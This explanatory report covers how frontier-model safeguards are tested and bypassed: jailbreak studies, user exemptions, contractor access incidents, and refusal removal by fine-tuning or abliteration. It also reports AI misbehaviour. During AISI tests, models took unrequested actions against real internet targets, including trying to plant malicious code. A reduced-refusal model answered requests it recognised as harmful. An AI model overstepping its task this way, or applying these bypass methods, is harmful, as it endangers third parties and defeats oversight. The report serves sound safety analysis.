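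Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic pays people who report jailbreaks through its bug bounty, and the title of its 2025 paper on its classifiers includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming", in which testers look for weaknesses before criminals find them. For Fable 5.1, the company hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

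One test ended without success after 74 hours and the other succeeded in seven, but they are hard to compare because they covered different subjects and set different goals. Also, 74 hours is not long for a criminal group or a state. Anthropic describes jailbreaking its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. It says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a powerful model. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

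In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Fable 5.1's filter flagged practically all of a set of harmful cyber exchanges. In another, an AI attacker without refusal training had up to 400 calls to the guarded model to complete a task such as building ransomware. The attacker could tell whenever the filter blocked it and could go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. The second test is more informative, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had a perfect record until someone attacked it.

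*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes that the same system card also shows that every successful break in the attack tests ran on the older model that handles Fable 5.1's blocked requests. Those attackers still got help, though it was less capable than they wanted. A fallback limits the damage only to the extent that the older model is weaker or better behaved.

The best evidence on OpenAI's models comes from outside testers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* measured how often attacks succeeded against 15 closed models, both with a single message and over a conversation. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, so a single-message test would make both models look much safer than they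 are.

Settings that users never see can matter as much as the choice of model. The success rate of attacks carried out over a conversation was almost 45 percentage points lower when Grok 4.1 Fast ran in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model's answer is good. Earlier research found that jailbreaks often made models worse at their tasks, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. A 2025 study of eight attacks measured losses from almost nothing to more than 90%. If the tax were reliably high, developers could worry less about jailbreaks, because attackers who got past the safeguards would have a much weaker model to use.

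In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Anthropic researchers tested whether the tax still applies to newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty and from expert testers, and the rest came from published research. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks covering graduate-level science, hazardous biology, virology and laboratory work. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would.

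They defined the loss as

*loss* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and *b* its accuracy with one. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. In absolute terms, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 20.4 percentage points to 7.1.

Much of the difference comes from the 19 jailbreaks that disguise the text of a request. The model has to undo the disguise before answering, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to do so. More capable models undid some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. With the other nine jailbreaks, the loss fell sharply from Haiku 4.5 to the next model up and stayed low for the more capable models.

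Performance under a jailbreak therefore improves faster from model to model than normal performance does. Haiku 4.5 kept about 67% of its accuracy under attack, and Opus 4.6 kept about 92%. Even if the two had been equally accurate without a jailbreak, Opus would have been 38% more accurate than Haiku with one, and Opus was more accurate to begin with. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 working normally on all five benchmarks, and on four of them it came within a few points of its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5. If the pattern continues, a jailbroken new model may be only slightly worse than the previous model.

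The average is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because the attacker can choose the jailbreak. The automated attack that beat Anthropic's filter reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and versions that were better at evading the filter did not make the answers any worse. The next best jailbreak got 84% of prompts past the filter on two of the three guarded models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14%. A few others often got through but reduced accuracy by about a third, and the filter stopped most of the remaining jailbreaks. An attacker without the best technique still gets a worse answer or, more often, none.

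Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on harder work. Averaged across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on a multi-step task. Real attacks involve this kind of work more often than multiple-choice questions, so the headline figures may understate the loss. But a developer would be unwise to count on a larger loss, since the experiment was small and more capable models have lost less performance when jailbroken.

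The finding matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that a model capable of giving dangerous help would be too impaired to do so once jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this argument unless the developer has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Without such a test, a cautious safety case would assume that anyone who gets past the safeguards has access to the model's full capabilities. The safety case would then depend on how hard the safeguards are to bypass and how quickly the developer detects a bypass.

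The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, but outside evidence supports its findings. AISI found that the forbidden information it obtained with universal jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give, and FAR.AI found the same with DeepSeek. Anthropic also had little to gain from reporting that a jailbreak gets past its own filters and leaves the model's capabilities almost intact.

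### What counts as a successful attack

Developers and attackers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened, since developers have an interest in defining the term narrowly and attackers in defining it broadly. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

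The Trajectory Labs test raised the same question. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed all 11, one as work on repairing a flaw and ten as defensive or educational requests, so none counted as a filter failure under its rules. An attacker would care only about whether the permitted answers added up to something useful, which a count of broken rules doesn't measure.

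Large tests rely on AI graders, which make mistakes. FAR.AI compared its grader with human judgments of 600 responses. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score above the 75% bar. The misses probably cluster among borderline answers, so the effect is probably smaller, but FAR.AI's counts are still more likely to be too low than too high. The grader did worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successes. That weakens one of the few encouraging results for xAI, that the expert's jailbreaks included ten universal ones for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

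Neither the grader nor the people who checked it could verify that the answers were correct. The human reviewers were experts in attacking models, not in weapons, and they looked for answers specific enough for a specialist to assess. FAR.AI had also built its marking guides from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A confident, detailed answer could count as a success even if it contained a mistake that would make it unworkable. AISI similarly warns that its own figures don't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

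There is also less published evidence on defences than on attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found that researchers had tested defences on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks. A defence that works in a laboratory may behave differently on a service with millions of users and attackers who adapt to it.

Studies of people using models are a better guide to whether a model's answers would help an attacker. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Someone who can write such a protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

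Anthropic ran a harder test on Mythos 5.2, the less restricted form of Fable 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to complete demanding research tasks with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Someone who fully jailbroke Fable 5.2's biology safeguards could expect similar help, completing weeks of reading and analysis in two days but getting poor advice about what would work.

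## What goes wrong when safeguards are switched off for selected users?

An attacker who can't get past a model's filters may be able to go through a user who is exempt from them. Anthropic's safeguards plan, published in May 2025 when the company first deployed its biology classifiers, already exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions.

When a developer exempts some users from its safety filter, an outsider can exploit the exemption instead of jailbreaking the model. To do so, the outsider has to become an exempt user, steal an exempt user's credentials or take over software that an exempt user runs. Whether that works depends on how well the developer checks identities, protects credentials and keeps records, not on how well its filter detects harmful requests.

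### Why developers keep less-guarded models

A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, even if it could answer correctly. So Anthropic makes a reduced-refusal version of each production model it tests. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), these versions let the company measure the worst case, in which someone steals the model or finds a highly effective jailbreak. The company also uses them to generate training examples for the filters and to simulate knowledgeable users in automated tests of other models.

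Some customers need exemptions from safeguards for their work. In February, a major life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the biology classifiers, and a few hundred people elsewhere were also exempt. Government staff with Secret or Top Secret clearance could use Claude Gov, a model for national security work, on isolated networks without the classifiers. Anthropic did not limit how many staff could do this, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances. Anthropic (2026) told researchers in a call for grant applications on rare diseases that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might also qualify for an exemption.

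In cybersecurity, the main argument for exemptions is that they give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model, and later to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to find and fix flaws before criminals or the general public had equally capable models.

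### What else changes when a model learns to refuse less

Anthropic's February report includes tests of a reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus 4.6, although the introduction to those tests calls it a version of Opus 4.5. One AI model held simulated conversations with the altered model, and another scored its behaviour. The altered model refused almost nothing, and its rare refusals involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights, the parameters that make up a model. It seldom refused even when its standing instructions told it to, so a customer could not have restored the safeguard through those instructions.

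Besides refusing less, the altered model was much more tolerant of cooperation with harmful requests when it graded other models' behaviour. Anthropic says it does not generally use such models as graders. This limit is important because the company uses them to help train its filters, and a lenient grader could teach a filter to let harmful requests through. The altered model also often reasoned that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway, so it could evidently still identify many of the harmful requests it no longer refused.

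The main worry about a model used for testing is that it might deliberately underperform, making the production model look safer than it is. Anthropic saw no clear evidence of this. Scores for deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of other recent models.

The results for Claude Gov are more relevant to misuse because people outside Anthropic use the model. Anthropic lightly retrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less in classified government work. The retrained model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, and Anthropic found that in some cases this "goes beyond the behaviors we intended to reduce refusals for". The company suggested that the model had generalised from the refusals it was trained to drop and had dropped others as well. Anthropic published no figures for the increase and redacted part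 of the discussion.

A developer can switch off a biology filter and leave the cyber filter running because the two are separate. Refusal training is harder to divide by subject, since training a model on a few examples of acceptable help with one kind of sensitive task may also make it more helpful with others. A developer that wants a narrow exemption therefore has a good reason to change the filter rather than retrain the model.

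In the section of its report on sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic judged that Claude Gov's extra compliance had little bearing on that risk but might matter for misuse. The isolated networks keep most outsiders away from Claude Gov, but they don't stop a cleared user from seeking help that the government never meant to authorise.

### How Anthropic vets users

Anthropic's main scheme for security professionals has three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

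| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

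Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Members keep some filters, adjusted to their tier, which may still block permitted work.

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of offensive security work. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

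These checks can show that an applicant is real and does security work, but they are much weaker evidence of what each employee will do with the access or who else might get it. An October version of Anthropic's page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists some of these dangers among its grounds for rejecting organisations. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Claude Gov serves some such customers, but on government-accredited networks.

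Anthropic also restricts what members can pass on. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and it may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products built on this access that let customers write their own prompts. Such a product would in effect give the exemption to people Anthropic had never vetted.

Credentials are the next weak point. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a model in a customer's name, so anyone who copies the key can pass for that customer. Defense Access members must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic's software enforces the key rules by keeping access inactive until a customer's settings comply, but the organisation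 only has to attest that it carries out background checks.

By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. Its earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded every organisation with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic now exempts some of them, which opens the programme to careful defenders but makes a stolen account harder to spot. According to a security blog's reading of the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

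In September Anthropic said that it had developed a similar programme with the US government to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. IntuitionLabs's (2026) guide to the model for life science research calls the programme the Life Sciences Verification Program and says it is invite-only. Inviting scientists gives Anthropic more control than accepting open applications, but the company may never consider capable scientists it doesn't know.

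### Why the number of exempt users matters

The limits of 75 and 25 users make sense even if every organisation vets its staff well. The formula for an attacker's repeated tries also applies to a group of exempt users, if each person independently has the same small chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it. If that chance is one in 100,000, an invented figure that would describe very trustworthy people, the probability of at least one such event in a year is 0.025% with 25 users, about 10% with 10,000 and about 39% with 50,000.

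In practice the events are not independent, because one vendor with poor screening could admit several dishonest people, and one flaw could expose many accounts. But the formula shows why vetting that is good enough for a small team may be inadequate for a large company.

Until November 2025, Anthropic could exempt a whole large organisation from its safeguards at once. It now exempts only those employees who can show that they need an exemption. The February report judged it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker might join as a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's key. It also said that Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time. The company did not know that tens of thousands of other people already had unfiltered access.

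### Eleven months without biology filters

AI developers pay many contractors to talk to models and rate their answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic works with these contractors through outside vendors, on what it calls human feedback platforms. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing on any of these platforms.

Anthropic disclosed on 14 August 2026, in its second risk report, that it had run contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

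The cause was a flag attached to traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. If the classifiers had kept logging without blocking, a reviewer might have noticed dangerous questions within days. Without those logs, anyone looking for misuse would have had to go back to the raw conversations, and nobody had a reason to do that.

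The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors. According to the August report, many vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to refer to the company's first chemical and biological threat model, which concerns individuals and small groups with limited resources. According to a footnote, before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough to gain access.

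The unplanned exemption was about five times as large as the biggest one Anthropic had knowingly given a company. It was also in a place Anthropic was not checking. The February report describes regular tests in which the company sent identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the filters blocked the same content on each. The tests did not include the human feedback platforms, and the August report acknowledges that the February one had not considered them as a source of risk.

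The February report also said that Anthropic had reduced after-the-fact monitoring for biological misuse because it had not found the results actionable enough. Monitoring the content of conversations might have revealed the gap if Anthropic had included contractors. The company later investigated the gap in much the same way.

### What Anthropic's review could find

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might be dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

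This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that none of them did. Anthropic names red teaming in a footnote as the job a would-be attacker might take, and dangerous questions would look like ordinary work in that job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. Even if all 30 were innocent, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for misuse in up to about one in ten of the whole group. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations, and the published accounts give no figure for how many it would miss.

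Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It thinks someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous but thinks a single conversation could also matter, because one good answer might solve a problem an attacker is stuck on. Anthropic had conceded in its February report that it could not be confident on this point.

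The company has since raised its February rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating relied on a safeguard that was not running for everyone. The August report also acknowledges "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which thezvi thinks is the right thing to worry about most. He writes that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them entirely.

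### The API key that reached Mythos Preview

A smaller incident on the same platforms involved deliberate wrongdoing. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that some contractors had unauthorised access to its models. The company confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work.

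One of those models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then releasing only to selected defenders. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biology classifiers to block requests. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the contractors had already had weeks of access. According to the February report, Anthropic paid specialist firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially from organisations with exemptions. Such a search finds keys that thieves try to sell but would miss contractors who kept a key for themselves. In this case, the warning came from outside.

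Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the biological risk from the incident as low. thezvi finds that plausible and would worry more about distillation. Criminals also steal keys from ordinary customers, but filters normally still apply to those keys. A key exempt from the filters is more valuable because the thief doesn't also need a jailbreak.

A seven-day limit on keys, like the one in the current cyber programme, would reduce how long a stolen key works. It would help less against a flaw that lets someone get a new key each week.

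### Exempt software and trusted testers

An attacker might be able to exploit an exemption without the user's key. Some exempt users run agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own and read web pages and files as they work. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent treats as instructions. If the agent is exempt, the attacker might get it to do work that the filters would block for anyone else.

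Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon by hijacking an exempt user's agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* emphasizes an economic argument for this view. Hijacked agents would provide free computing for many ordinary tasks, so if it were easy to hijack them reliably and in large numbers, criminals would probably be doing it already, and no large operation has come to light. This is reasonable evidence against an easy way to hijack agents at scale, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who studies one exempt laboratory and needs to succeed only a few times.

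Trusted users can also cause harm without meaning to. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

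The institute is among the most trustworthy users a developer could find, and it had a good reason to want the safeguards off. Vetting could not have prevented these actions, because nobody asked for them. Earlier the same month, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was also being tested without safeguards. A tester who removes a model's filters therefore needs stronger barriers around the test, especially between the model and the internet.

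### The case for trusted access

Despite these failures, the case for exempting some users is strong. Without exemptions, a developer would have to either loosen its filters for everyone or keep them strict and send specialists elsewhere. A virologist without an exemption, for example, still has to use a weaker model than Fable. Exempting a few dozen identified testers gives far fewer people the chance to do harm than permitting the same work for the public, and the developer knows whom to investigate if something goes wrong.

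The benefits to defenders can be large. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Those flaws must still be repaired before anyone is protected, but owners can't repair flaws they don't know about. Defenders' head start is also temporary, so slow vetting reduces its benefit. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are already exceeding its two-week target because of high demand.

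The two contractor incidents are also weak evidence of how well formal vetting works, because Anthropic had not put these contractors through its checks for trusted customers and none of them had asked for an exemption. They are better evidence that a developer can lose track of who is exempt. If Anthropic had required each of the 50,000 contractors to apply for unfiltered access and show a need for it, most would presumably never have had it. The cyber programme's caps and expiring keys address this problem directly, as does granting access role by role, as long as these measures cover every route to the model.

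Vetting favours organisations with certificates, public records and staff to fill in the forms, and independent researchers can't apply for the higher cyber tiers. Reviewing the most sensitive cases with the US government may improve the checks, but it also gives that government influence over who can test critical systems in other countries.

Outsiders can't yet judge how often exemptions fail. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an external review of the company's risk reports, had not done so when the August report came out. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those companies may have no such gaps, may not have found them, or may have chosen not to report them.

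## What happens when anyone can remove the safeguards?

When contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic closed the route they had used the same day it found out. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off access this way, because anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. The developer also can't tell who these people are.

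A downloaded copy of a model comes without the developer's account checks, filters and monitoring. Some developers publish a filter with the model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which anyone with the weights can undo. Some attackers don't need to undo it, since Struppek and colleagues got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals with prompts alone.

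The developer of a closed model can also correct its mistakes. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber filter in June 2026 to block a reported bypass, and the new version applied to everyone. If someone finds a way past an open model's refusals, the developer can fix the next model, but copies people have already downloaded stay the same. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that outsiders can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, and that releasing one may be "catastrophically irreversible".

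A published model's safeguards tend to weaken over time as people find better ways to remove them. An attacker working on a private computer also has unlimited tries, and nobody else sees the failed ones.

### Removing refusals by further training

People remove a model's refusals either by training it further, which is called fine-tuning, or by editing its weights directly. Businesses use fine-tuning to teach a model their terminology or style. If the training examples show the model helping with harmful requests, it learns to help with such requests, including ones that were not in the examples.

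In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Training the model on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its safeguards, though much less.

The second result is awkward for providers, because screening training data for harmful examples will not catch harmless ones that weaken a model's safety training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran a range of published attacks and defences under the same conditions and again found that harmless examples could compromise safety training. A company that customises a chatbot may therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

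*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025), published by FAR.AI in February 2025, tested stronger models. It fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, all four refused almost every request in a standard test, and the highest score for harmful help was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

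Scores like these can be misleading. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but the researchers read its answers and found that their quality had fallen badly and the model had stopped reasoning. They instead reported results for a different version, after checking that it typically gave detailed answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic screened the training examples that customers uploaded, but Murphy and colleagues got past both screens. Google did not block harmful examples. The researchers thought a simple filter on the fine-tuned models' answers would have stopped their attacks on all three closed models. DeepSeek can't impose such a filter on someone who has downloaded R1.

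Providers seem to have been slow to respond. When the team published its full paper in July 2025, it reported that newer models appeared, if anything, more vulnerable. According to OpenAI's developer documentation from that year, however, the company tests the customised model itself across 13 categories of harm before the customer can use it. This should catch a model that has become generally compliant. It is less likely to catch a backdoor, which Li and colleagues describe as training that makes a model misbehave only when a particular cue appears. The tests would have to include that cue. A provider can also limit the damage by choosing which models to offer for customisation. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation, so a customer who removed its safeguards still had a fairly weak model.

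### Removing refusals by editing the weights

Direct editing came later and is usually quicker. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made the model much more willing to answer. Others turned the finding into a technique called abliteration, then built free tools that automate it.

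*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a *Financial Times* article reprinted in the *Irish Times*, describes how *FT* journalists used one of these tools on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told them he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before launch.

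The most serious case so far is GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

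Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that abliteration, one of the simple techniques for removing safeguards, lowered a model's scores on three public tests of refusal from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is cheap for a criminal group, and only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can download the result.

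Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers see open models as dangerous. But the main findings don't depend on trusting Anthropic, because the US government's testers at CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and others have since removed its safeguards too.

Studies disagree about how much skill a model keeps after editing. Fasano and colleagues saw no significant loss in GLM-5.3. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports the opposite for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders, ran 82 attacks on a practice cloud network. The original model gained administrator control in 20.5% of its runs and the abliterated versions in 2.3%, which would be about eight successes in 39 runs against one in 43. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who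 edited the Qwen model may have done it badly, or long tasks may expose damage that shorter tests miss. Either way, neither attackers nor defenders can assume they know how well a stripped model works compared with the original.

### The market for stripped models

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR story from May, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. By July, more than 6,500 models there had labels indicating removed safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Weidmann says people have made over 3,500 models with his tool and downloaded them 13 million times.

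These figures show how easy stripped models are to find, but not how many people use them. The counts could overstate use, because one uploader may publish the same model in several formats and one user may download dozens of models. They could also be too low. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how cybercriminals use uncensored models, describes how hard it is to identify such models among the vast number on Hugging Face.

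Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber use. In November, Stokel-Walker found that other models without refusals from the same uploader were still available, along with several that other people openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one. GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's tool, told the *Financial Times* that it allows code that could be used to develop malware because of its educational value.

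Taking down a model with its safeguards removed doesn't delete the copies people have already saved, but it does make the model harder to find for people who couldn't produce one themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks it still matters whether the result is offered to everyone.

Hardware is another obstacle to removing a large model's safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights would take up about 640 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter and about 160 gigabytes after heavy compression, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now strip a model, which may be true of small models.

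Paid services remove this obstacle by running the model for the customer. The best-known is Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 that it advertises for offensive cyber work other models refuse, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had announced two weeks of safety work before it would publish GLM-5.3's weights. If Z.ai kept to that timetable, Abliteration.ai's version went on sale about three days after the weights were published.

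A service that removes AI safeguards starts at $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). On 23 October, Wright (2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*) reported that Abliteration had introduced a cheaper version of its AI. The launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and while website owners were still rushing to fix the flaws.

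The company told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own rules. One of the founders wants to help defenders "move as fast as possible" by letting them imitate attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors as its intended customers.

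Anthropic makes the same argument for its cyber programme, but it asks penetration testers for accreditations, client references and background checks before it loosens the filters. Abliteration.ai had no robust identity checks when TechCrunch wrote about it, and by default it keeps no record of what customers ask, though it could add both. A company that runs a model without safeguards on its own servers can filter requests, monitor use and close accounts just as the original developer could, which is why the Combating Terrorism Center wants safety obligations to extend to companies that host models.

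### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals reveals much less about how to make a biological weapon if the model never learned how. Developers can try to prevent it from learning by filtering the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models knew much less about that subject and did about as well as usual on others.

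The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone who connects a filtered model to a search engine, or who already has the right documents, gets around part of the protection.

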